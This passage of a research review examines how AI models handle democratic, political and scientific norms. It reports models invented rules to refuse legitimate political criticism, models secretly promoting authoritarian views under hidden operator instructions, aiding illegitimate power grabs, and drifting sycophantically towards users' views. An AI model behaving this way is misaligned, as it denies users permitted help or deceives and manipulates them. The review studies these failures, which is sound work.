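The researchers easily overcame that reluctance in 15 of the 17 models by adding a hidden instruction to promote authoritarian views secretly. A company operating a public chatbot can add hidden instructions in the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused, and YandexGPT 5 carried on as before. Most of the models therefore followed a democratic norm by default but abandoned it when an operator told them to do the opposite.

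### Requests to gain or entrench power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, would help users to change who holds power. The 576 requests covered settings from the workplace to government. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests that would give the user power without reducing anyone else's, 14.5 per cent of requests to reduce someone else's power without any gain for the user, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone else. Refusal rates rose in this order for all 24 models.

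The models refused 13.8 per cent of the time when the user wanted to take power from an individual and 41.3 per cent of the time when the user wanted to take it from a whole society. General caution doesn't explain this rise, because there was no such trend in a control set of requests that models often refuse for other reasons.

The pattern suggests some resistance to concentrated power, but it does not yet show that the models have absorbed a democratic norm. Democratic norms mostly concern how people gain power, and the researchers deliberately left that out of their requests. A model should help a candidate write a campaign leaflet, for example, even though she is trying to take power from the incumbent. A better test would pair requests with the same goal, one relying on persuading voters and the other on preventing them from voting.

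Two further results fit a democratic norm poorly. A norm against entrenchment should make a model least likely to help users who are already dominant, but the user's existing power made no detectable difference for any single type of request. A small effect appeared only when the researchers pooled the three types. Equal standing would require the same answer whichever nationality stood to gain power, but the models helped others take power from Americans slightly more readily than they helped Americans take power from others. This held whichever country the model came from.

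In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Hall tested five models in March 2026 with requests whose purpose was clearly illegitimate, such as weakening the independence of courts or punishing critics. When he stated the purpose openly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 per cent.

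Euphemistic wording made the models only a little more compliant. But when Hall asked for routine changes to software that was plainly built for an authoritarian purpose, all five models complied almost every time. Occasionally a model mentioned a concern but still did the work. Hall concludes that models can't yet judge the larger projects they contribute to, even where the developer's published rules clearly apply. This failure is different from giving in to pressure. A clerk who doesn't realise that a list of names is for the secret police may still have good principles. To tell the two failures apart, an experimenter could first ask the model what the project is for and then repeat the request. If the model identified the purpose correctly and still helped, ignorance couldn't explain its compliance.

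Hall used language models to score the answers and had not yet checked their scores against human ratings. *Free Systems trains Claude directly*, a later post in the same newsletter, reports that Anthropic has adopted his test. The test may therefore become less informative about what models learn from their training text. The post recommends keeping new scenarios secret so that developers can't train models on them.

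### Criticising governments

Citizens also need to be able to criticise those in power. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of ten models by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content. The Board asked for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14 per cent of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 per cent of those about countries that restrict it. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply.

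Some models cited a rule against criticising named leaders when refusing a request, but then wrote flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles III. They were evidently not following the rule they cited, and the Board found no sign that the rule existed.

When the Board asked for opinions, models were more likely to recommend supporting governments that allow free speech, often citing democratic values. Yet they gave less help to critics of repressive governments. Concern for the user's safety may explain part of this, since protesting is more dangerous in a police state, and models often cited that danger when they advised against protest. The Board used few prompts and says it can't identify the cause. In *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, Tang quotes Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School, who offers another possible explanation, that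 models inherit inequalities in who has the power to produce and suppress information.

Earlier research found that Chinese censors often tolerate criticism of the government but suppress posts that could help people organise. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, looked for this pattern in language models. They gave ten models the same political requests set in China, in a foreign country or in a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused considerably more often when the setting was China. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request would bring people together than on whether it favoured the government, and they tended to refuse even requests to organise peaceful pro-government demonstrations.

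The refusals look more like a rule about who may organise than a repetition of the opinions in state media, since a model repeating those opinions should have helped with a pro-government rally. This suggests that a model's conduct can reflect an institution's norms as well as its opinions. The norm is authoritarian, however, and it may not have come from the training text. Chinese regulations require developers to restrict content that threatens state power, and Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the refusals come from training text, post-training or something else. The models also refused some mere criticism, so they did not reproduce the censors' distinction exactly.

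### Even-handedness between parties

Counts of left and right stances measure which policies a model favours, but a model could favour one party's policies and still describe both parties fairly. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) comes closer to testing fair treatment. It compares models' predicted votes with real parliamentary votes and reports a clear negative bias towards right-wing conservative parties, as well as a left or centrist lean on policy. The simplest way to separate unfairness from policy preference is to show a model the same motion twice, changing only the name of the party that proposed it.

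Models may also become less neutral as a conversation goes on. Vetto, a website that publishes tests of AI models, simulated long conversations about elections between models and voters of nine political types, defined by their social and economic views. To pass, a model had to keep its position stable and avoid endorsing a side, among other requirements. Grok 4.3 passed 72 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 30 per cent. The most common failure was drifting towards the user's opinion under sustained pressure.

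A model that drifts equally towards every user's views would show no bias on average but would tell supporters of each party that they were right. Vetto also found that the pass rates depended on the voter's politics. Four models judged the conversations, so the exact ranking needs independent confirmation.

An experimenter could test more directly whether a model states opposing views fairly by asking it to write the best case for each party and having that party's supporters rate it. If conservatives rated their case weak while socialists rated theirs strong, the model would have failed, even if both cases were polite.

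### Speaking for a group

Some researchers use models to draft statements on behalf of a whole group. Lazar and Manuali (2024) review these projects in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. In one, researchers looked for the statements that caused the least disagreement and asked a model to turn them into policy. This method finds common ground, but it disadvantages minorities, because the demand that matters most to a small group is often the one everyone else disputes.

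A method called generative social choice gives minorities more protection. A model proposes several statements, which together must represent every sufficiently large group with shared views. If 100 people are to receive five statements, each group of 20 with shared views is entitled to one. A group of 20 tenants who agree on rent control must therefore be represented even if the other 80 people oppose it, but a group of 12 has no such guarantee.

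In a test on abortion policy, 84 per cent of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. This is a good result, but it doesn't show whether the remaining 16 per cent were spread across all groups or all belonged to one, which would be unfair. Researchers should report satisfaction separately for each minority, and check whether its members still recognise their reasons in the final text as well as their conclusion.

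*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) extends the question to political parties. Gudiño-Rosero built simulated Swiss lawmakers from parliamentary records and had them deliberate, to see whether the resulting statements covered more of a party's internal range of views than its official communications do. He also studied how participants can manipulate such systems to suppress some opinions and amplify others. Fairness to minorities therefore depends on how well the system resists manipulation as well as on how the model summarises honest contributions.

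Even a perfectly fair summary might not be democratic. Lazar and Manuali argue that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so automating them loses something even when the result is good. Where people are unequal and disagree deeply, they also need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their interests. If a model predicted exactly how a town would vote on a new road, and the council acted on the prediction instead of holding the vote, the decision would be the same. But residents would have had no chance to persuade one another, and the losing side would have no count to check.

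Supporters of these tools can reply that officials already summarise public consultations, that their summaries also omit things and introduce bias, and that many submissions would otherwise go unread. Lazar and Manuali acknowledge the problem. They would keep models out of formal decisions but think they could help people find information, form groups and hold leaders to account. Their argument also limits what any test in this field can show, because a model can represent every view fairly, and so follow a norm of good reporting, without taking part in self-government.

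### Should a model be neutral about democracy?

Neutrality between parties is a familiar ideal for public servants, though *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* argues that nobody has defined political neutrality well enough to measure departures from it. Neutrality about democracy itself is more controversial, and Hall sets out both positions. The first is that models do a growing share of people's work, so a model without the right values will become a tool for anyone who wants to abuse power. Autocrats have always needed clerks and police officers, some of whom refused to cooperate, and a model that never refuses would remove that obstacle.

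Refusing authoritarian requests, however, requires someone to decide which requests are authoritarian. A request to streamline content moderation could be routine administration or part of a system of repression, and the model often has too little information to distinguish them. If models refuse whatever sounds suspicious, they become useless for much legitimate government work. Private companies would also be deciding what an elected government may do, which is hard to reconcile with democracy.

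It helps to distinguish discussing undemocratic ideas from helping to carry them out. A model can explain the case for monarchy or one-party rule as fairly as it explains the case for elections, and still decline to help a government jail its opponents. Neutrality between parties even seems to require refusing such help, because a model that helped one party outlaw the rest would not be treating them equally. The distinction doesn't settle cases in which both sides claim to defend democracy. Supporters of a court reform may say that it returns power to voters, while opponents say that it frees the government from legal limits. In such cases, a model should probably explain both arguments and help either side make its case.

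Researchers face the same difficulty in deciding what counts as a democratic answer. Einwiller and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations reflect a Western standpoint. Their questionnaires count strong commitment to traditional norms as one component of authoritarianism, although many religious conservatives are loyal democrats. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an index based partly on European Union law and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. A model could score badly on the index by reflecting another democracy's law, for instance on the limits of free speech.

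The Oversight Board offers a partial answer by appealing to international human rights law, which protects political criticism and isn't specific to one region. But researchers can't simply accept every government's idea of democracy. In the experiment with scripted Chinese news, a model learned to describe a one-party state as a form of democracy. A more defensible test would focus on a few rules that parliamentary, presidential, religious and secular democracies share, such as letting peaceful opponents compete and leaving office after a defeat. Annotators from several such countries could then discard any question if they disagreed about which answer was democratic.

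## What developers add, and what deployed assistants say

Nearly all the models in the tests of scientific, legal and democratic norms were finished assistants. Their answers are weak evidence of what pretraining teaches, because developers change a model's behavior after pretraining, partly by means outside the model. An assistant that declines to help a government jail its critics may do so because of the writing about free speech in its pretraining text, or because of a paragraph its developer added later.

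### What comes between the corpus and the answer

Raters respond to tone as well as accuracy, so training a model on their preferences can make it sound more careful without making it better at weighing evidence. The answers it learns from may also have a political lean, as the post-training data for OLMo 3 did.

Developers also write principles describing how the assistant should behave. They can train a model on documents that explain the principles, as Anthropic does, or have another model grade its answers against them.

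System instructions, or a system prompt, are text that the developer places before the user's first message, usually where the user can't see it. A business that builds a product on the model can add its own. These instructions don't change the numbers inside the model, and someone can rewrite them in an afternoon.

Finally, many assistants search the web and put what they find into the prompt. Their answers then depend on how the search engine ranks pages, and they inherit the faults of that ranking. *Consensus machines*, an essay on the climate science website Skeptical Science, says that NASA often comes near the top of Google's results for questions about the climate. The essay therefore overstates the problem when it says that Google returns whatever is most popular with internet users.

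Suppose an assistant says that the trials of a herbal cold remedy are too small to show whether it works. To find out where this caution came from, an experimenter would switch off web search, then remove the system instructions, then ask earlier versions of the model the same question, going back to the base model. Outsiders can do all of this only with open models such as OLMo 3. With a commercial assistant, they can at least compare the website with the API, which lets programmers send prompts to a model without most of the website's additions.

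### One pseudo-scientific claim and several versions of Grok

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, made this comparison using a claim modelled on the work of Frank Salter, a former Max Planck biologist. Evolutionary biologists accept that animals can spread their genes by helping close relatives. Salter extends this to whole ethnic groups and treats migration as a threat to a group's genes. Mainstream biologists reject the extension. The paper explains that people within an ethnic group differ genetically about as much as the groups differ from one another, so an ethnic group isn't a family in any useful biological sense.

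Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked more than 25 versions of Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini to rate the claim from 0 to 100 based on current scientific evidence. They also included two controls. The models gave a standard description of natural selection 95 to 100 on average, and gave 0 to 5 to the discredited idea that the children of muscular parents are born muscular. Ignorance of basic biology therefore can't explain the differences on Salter's claim.

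In November, through the API, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the claim an average of 74.8, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave it 15, a fivefold difference. Scarso and colleagues report scores two to five times those of all other models, but the low end of that range should be slightly lower. In their own data, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the claim 45, and 74.8 is only 1.7 times that. Grok 3 and Grok 4 gave it 30 and 24.2, similar to other companies' models. The high scores therefore came from the Fast versions, which supplied the default Grok on the social network X, and not from all of xAI's models.

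| Model and access | Date | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, website | Late October to early November 2025 | 33.2 (from 10 to 92) |
| Grok 4, website | 8–11 November 2025 | 71.0 (from 70 to 75) |
| Grok 4, API | Both periods | 24.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, website | Late November 2025 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, API | Late November 2025 | 74.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, website | February 2026 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, API | February 2026 | 75.0 |

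Grok 4's score on the website jumped within about two weeks while its API score stayed steady, so something other than the model behind the API must have changed. On 7 November Elon Musk, who owns xAI, shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the company published no explanation. New instructions could have caused the jump, or the website could have begun passing questions to Grok 4 Fast, whose API score of 70.0 almost exactly matches the website's new score.

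Scarso and colleagues conclude that a commercial model's stance depends on how the company deploys it and is not a stable property of the model. The website results support this, but the API results don't. Through the API, Grok 4 stayed between 24 and 25 and Grok 4.1 Fast stayed at about 75 throughout testing. Because these are separate models, the gap could come from their training. The February average of 5.5 doesn't reflect a stance either, because thirteen of the fifteen replies were a bare zero and the other two were 40 and 42, which the researchers interpret as a malfunction.

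The study used only one disputed claim, which begins with accepted biology and ends with an unsupported conclusion. The prompt also forbade any explanation, so a score of 40 might mean that the model accepted the biology and rejected the conclusion. Separate ratings for each sentence would show whether Grok's Fast versions endorse the conclusion about ethnic groups.

Some models refused to give a number. On the website, Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times, on the grounds that a score would lend scientific credibility to an ideologically loaded framing. Through the API, it gave a score of 25 every time. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs in November and 3 of 20 in February. The next versions of both models gave scores. The researchers think refusal was the most defensible response. But organized skepticism seems to call for examining the claim, and a low score with reasons would give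 the user more information than a refusal. The prompt allowed only a number, however, so a model could not give reasons without disobeying it.

### What the published principles ask for

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should follow evidence where it leads, examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones, and express no more confidence than it has. On political questions, its role is compared to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people of every persuasion. Claude should normally keep its own views on hot-button issues to itself, but it should say plainly what the evidence shows when the evidence is clear, even if some people won't like it. Under the constitution, Claude should also not help anyone seize power illegitimately. The criteria for legitimacy are whether people gain power through a fair process,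 remain accountable and act openly, and these are close to the democratic norms discussed in this report.

OpenAI's principles, called the Model Spec, have included a chapter on seeking the truth together with the user since February 2025. Under this chapter, the assistant should have no agenda of its own, express uncertainty, and not flatter. By default it should take an objective point of view. On a contested question it should describe the main positions fairly, though it need not give a poorly supported position the same weight as a well-supported one. A later addition commits OpenAI not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic processes. The Model Spec covers democratic institutions much more briefly than Anthropic's discussion of power does.

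In 2025, xAI's most informative public statements of principle were Grok's system prompts, which the company began publishing that May. In one prompt, xAI told Grok to be extremely skeptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. The company named truth-seeking and neutrality as core beliefs there, but it didn't explain how to weigh evidence and gave no rules about elections or courts. The instruction about authority resembles Rauch's rule that nobody has personal authority, but Rauch pairs that rule with checking by other people, and Grok could distrust an authority without any check of its claims.

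Such instructions can matter a great deal. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update outside the underlying language model, which had restored old instructions telling Grok to reply like a human and reflect the tone of the post it was answering. An ideal predictor already tends to continue in the style of the preceding text, and these instructions encouraged that tendency. If xAI's account is right, Grok repeated the prevailing opinions in the conversations it joined because its instructions put matching those conversations above its other principles.

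### Whether the principles teach norms or call on them

A developer who tells a model to act like a civil servant is relying on what the model already knows about civil servants. Anthropic's constitution openly relies on such knowledge when it says that it uses words such as "good" and "wise" in their ordinary senses unless it says otherwise, since a model can have learned those senses only from other text. OpenAI's Model Spec also relies on existing knowledge, but it adds many sample exchanges that teach the model by showing better and worse answers. The Grok prompts rely on existing knowledge almost entirely, since a few words about truth-seeking can't teach a model what counts as evidence.

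Some of the rules, however, are specific to assistants. Human writing contains few precedents for a speaker who talks with millions of strangers at once, takes instructions from a business it can't identify, and must decide which of those instructions to reveal. Even reticence about politics is a choice among human norms, since civil servants are expected to keep their political opinions private at work and newspaper columnists are expected to publish theirs.

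An experimenter could test how much a model has already learned about a principle from its training text by comparing short and long statements of that principle. One set of prompts would only tell the model to be as impartial as a civil servant, and another would spell out what impartiality requires in each kind of case. If the model behaved equally well under both, the long version would have added little. As a control, the experimenter would repeat the test with an invented profession that has its own unusual rules of conduct. The short version should fail in this case, because no text about the profession exists. Running the short civil servant prompt on both talkie-1930 and its web-trained twin would show whether the two models behave the same way when told to act like a "civil servant".

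How much instruction or training an assistant needs to behave well helps us judge where it got the norm. If a brief instruction is enough to make a model impartial, post-training has mostly selected a norm that was in the corpus, but if the model needs thousands of examples, the developer has probably supplied much of the norm.

### Do models share their creators' ideology?

Even developers with similar written principles could produce models with different politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to tell them about a person, such as Edward Snowden, rather than answer a questionnaire. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of that person, from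 very negative to very positive. They did this for 3,991 political figures in the United Nations' six official languages, leaving out languages a model didn't support.

The researchers also tagged each figure with positions such as support for the European Union or opposition to multiculturalism. They then averaged each model's ratings of the figures who shared a tag, and looked for the patterns that best separated the models. The strongest ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation. The second, from criticism of China to support for a multipolar world with free markets, accounted for 11.3 per cent.

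Answers varied with both the language of the question and the developer's region. Chinese models answering in Chinese were much more favourable towards Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders than American models answering in English, which were more favourable towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable towards progressive figures than xAI's Grok, which was more favourable towards figures associated with national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model was closer to official positions than Alibaba's. The researchers suggest this is because Baidu serves the domestic market while Alibaba also competes abroad.

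The title claims more than the study measured. Buyl and colleagues didn't survey the people who made the models, so "the ideology of their creators" mostly means the country or company a model came from. The title also fits some of the results badly, since the OpenAI and Anthropic models were close to Grok, and Meta's were close to Gemini. Most people wouldn't pair these companies that way based on their leaders' politics. Each model also judged its own descriptions, so a model that described two people in equally warm terms but rated one description as more positive would appear to prefer that person. The findings also come from 19 models that are now old.

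The differences between regions don't show whether post-training is responsible. The researchers note that developers both select the training text and adjust the model later, and they did not try to separate the effects. Baidu's model might praise a Chinese leader because of its post-training or because its training text contains more official news. Like other ratings of leaders, the descriptions also reflect opinions about people rather than norms.

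### Do assistants move people towards expert opinion?

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, argues that assistants share a tendency that matters more than such differences. His central claim, in an essay called "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" published in his newsletter on 3 March 2026, is that social media moved influence from experts to the masses and that language models are "a technocratising force" that moves it back (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

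The argument starts from a difference between social media and AI assistants. On social media anyone can publish, so voters see opinions that editors used to keep out, including conspiracy theories and quack medicine. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that summarised the essay, Williams thinks this exposure helped populists more than any viral fake story did. Assistants give everyone answers from the same few models, and the developers want those answers to be accurate because customers pay for accuracy. Williams builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews, who argues in *Pro-social media* that language models bring people's beliefs closer together. Matthews cites an OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use was asking for information or advice rather than getting a task done.

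According to Hvylya, Williams calls the thesis highly speculative and says it rests mainly on his own use of the models. He expects only a marginal effect. He also accepts that experts are often biased or mistaken, and that a public that relies on the same few assistants may end up with a narrower range of ideas. In Mounk's interview with him, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, he says there is "enormous uncertainty at almost every level" about what AI will do to society.

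John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tested the idea later that month, using tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society. He reports that all the popular chatbots nudged people from extreme positions towards moderate ones closer to expert opinion. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right on average, so its owner's influence and the moderating effect may both be real.

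Moderate opinion can differ from expert opinion, however. If half of a country's politicians want to spend nothing on a disease and half want to spend a billion, the moderate answer is half a billion, whatever epidemiologists recommend. A chatbot that always looked for the middle would agree with experts only when they held the middle position. A chatbot's influence on someone's opinion may also fade after the conversation. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper by political scientists that had not yet passed peer review, predicts that AI will reinforce people's habits more than it changes them, because most people will continue to read little political news and lasting changes of opinion are hard to produce.

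Assistants can also make people's views diverge. *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, contrasts Burn-Murdoch's column with reports of "AI psychosis", cases in which conversations with a chatbot seem to feed a user's delusions. Sycophancy also works against convergence in less dramatic cases.

### When experts and the public disagree

Williams's thesis predicts that an assistant will give the expert answer when the public disagrees with experts. Assistants' good scores on TruthfulQA are consistent with that, and every model that Scarso and colleagues tested gave the expert answer on natural selection, which many people reject. But the expert answer may have been more common in the models' training text, especially in text that developers selected for quality.

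A better test would use questions on which specialists disagree with both the public and most of the training documents. Genetically modified food is a suitable topic. In 2014 surveys by the Pew Research Center, 88 per cent of scientists and 37 per cent of American adults said it was generally safe to eat. The experimenter would look for narrower questions about it on which most documents in an open corpus give the public's answer, then put them to an assistant built from a model trained on that corpus. If the assistant gave the specialists' answer, it could not simply be repeating the most common answer in the corpus.

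Even that would show deference to experts, which is only part of what the norms of science require. An assistant that had absorbed the specialists' methods would also detect when the evidence no longer supported their consensus, as in the example of the retracted drug trial. This is the more important test because, as Williams himself points out, experts are often wrong. If an assistant only repeated experts, a public that relied on it would have no protection against a mistake the whole profession shared.

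### Fewer different answers

An assistant can give a sensible answer to each person who asks and still do harm by giving everyone the same one. Suppose ten laboratories are studying a disease, and the leading hypothesis has a 70 per cent chance of being right and its rival 30 per cent. If each laboratory asks an assistant which to pursue, the best advice for any one of them may be to pursue the leading hypothesis. But if all ten do so, nobody tests the rival, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the whole field is pursuing the wrong hypothesis. Science relies partly on stubborn people such as Bragg to prevent this.

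The near-unanimous approval of President Biden in the OpinionQA study and the small variation in models' legal decisions suggest that post-training narrows the range of a model's answers. Claude models and Gemini 3 Pro also often gave Salter's claim exactly the same score in every API run. This is partly because the researchers had set the models to choose their most probable output, though GPT and some Grok models varied more under the same setting.

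The effect may extend to what people write themselves. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute found that language models consistently changed the direction of social media posts on contested topics, even when told to preserve the original meaning. In simulated social networks, these small changes added up and moved opinion. Some people in real networks notice and object, so the simulation shows a possible effect but not its size. The finding is still worrying for democracy because equal standing requires that citizens' own opinions reach the debate, rather than an assistant's version of them.

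Differences between companies offer some protection. Buyl and colleagues found that models vary considerably, even within one country, and consider this healthy. They recommend that regulators prevent a few companies from dominating the market, since one popular assistant could shift the political leaning of everything people write with it. But political variety alone isn't enough, because assistants with different politics can still make the same statistical mistakes.

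### Rules in the United States

Governments have begun to set rules for the views that models express. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

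In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance directing agencies to put both conditions into their contracts and to obtain documents from the seller, such as its acceptable use rules and a summary of how it trained and tested the model. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the conditions. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public, though a developer may find it cheaper to maintain one model for everybody.

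The truth-seeking condition is close to the scientific norms of stating uncertainty and judging claims by evidence. The neutrality condition is harder to apply. The order names only one example of an ideological dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion, which the president's opponents support. The two conditions can also conflict when the evidence supports a claim that one party rejects, as Hagendorff's argument about honest models suggests.

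Buyl and colleagues warned about such rules before the order existed. They argue that ideological neutrality has no clear definition, so a government that enforces it can use it against views it dislikes. They would rather have developers disclose the choices that affect a model's politics. The guidance goes partway toward this by asking for documents. But documents about a model's principles are a poor substitute for testing how it behaves, as the trading-charter experiment showed.

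### Rules in China

China regulates both the training text and the answers. Its interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. They must also take steps to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment.

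A technical document of February 2024 explained how providers could check their compliance. Before using a source of training text, they should sample it and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful, a category that includes breaches of core socialist values. They should also test the finished service with at least 500 questions it ought to refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. At least 500 further questions cover subjects that include China's political system and history, and the service may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

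The limit on refusals prevents a cautious developer from complying by having the assistant decline every political question. The assistant has to say something about China's political system, and what it says must be acceptable. The measures require both accuracy and a particular political outlook, but don't specify which takes priority when they conflict. Merton's norm of organized skepticism would apply even to doctrines that the state holds sacred.

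Developers can comply with the rules by cleaning the corpus, training the assistant or adding a filter, so the source of the refusals that Liu and colleagues found can't be traced from the rules alone. Some Chinese companies release base models as well as assistants, so researchers could give both the same requests, including the ones for pro-government rallies. For the base model, they would have to write each request as an unfinished document, such as a leaflet that breaks off after its first line. If the base model readily completed the leaflets and the assistant refused, the refusals would have come from post-training rather than the corpus.
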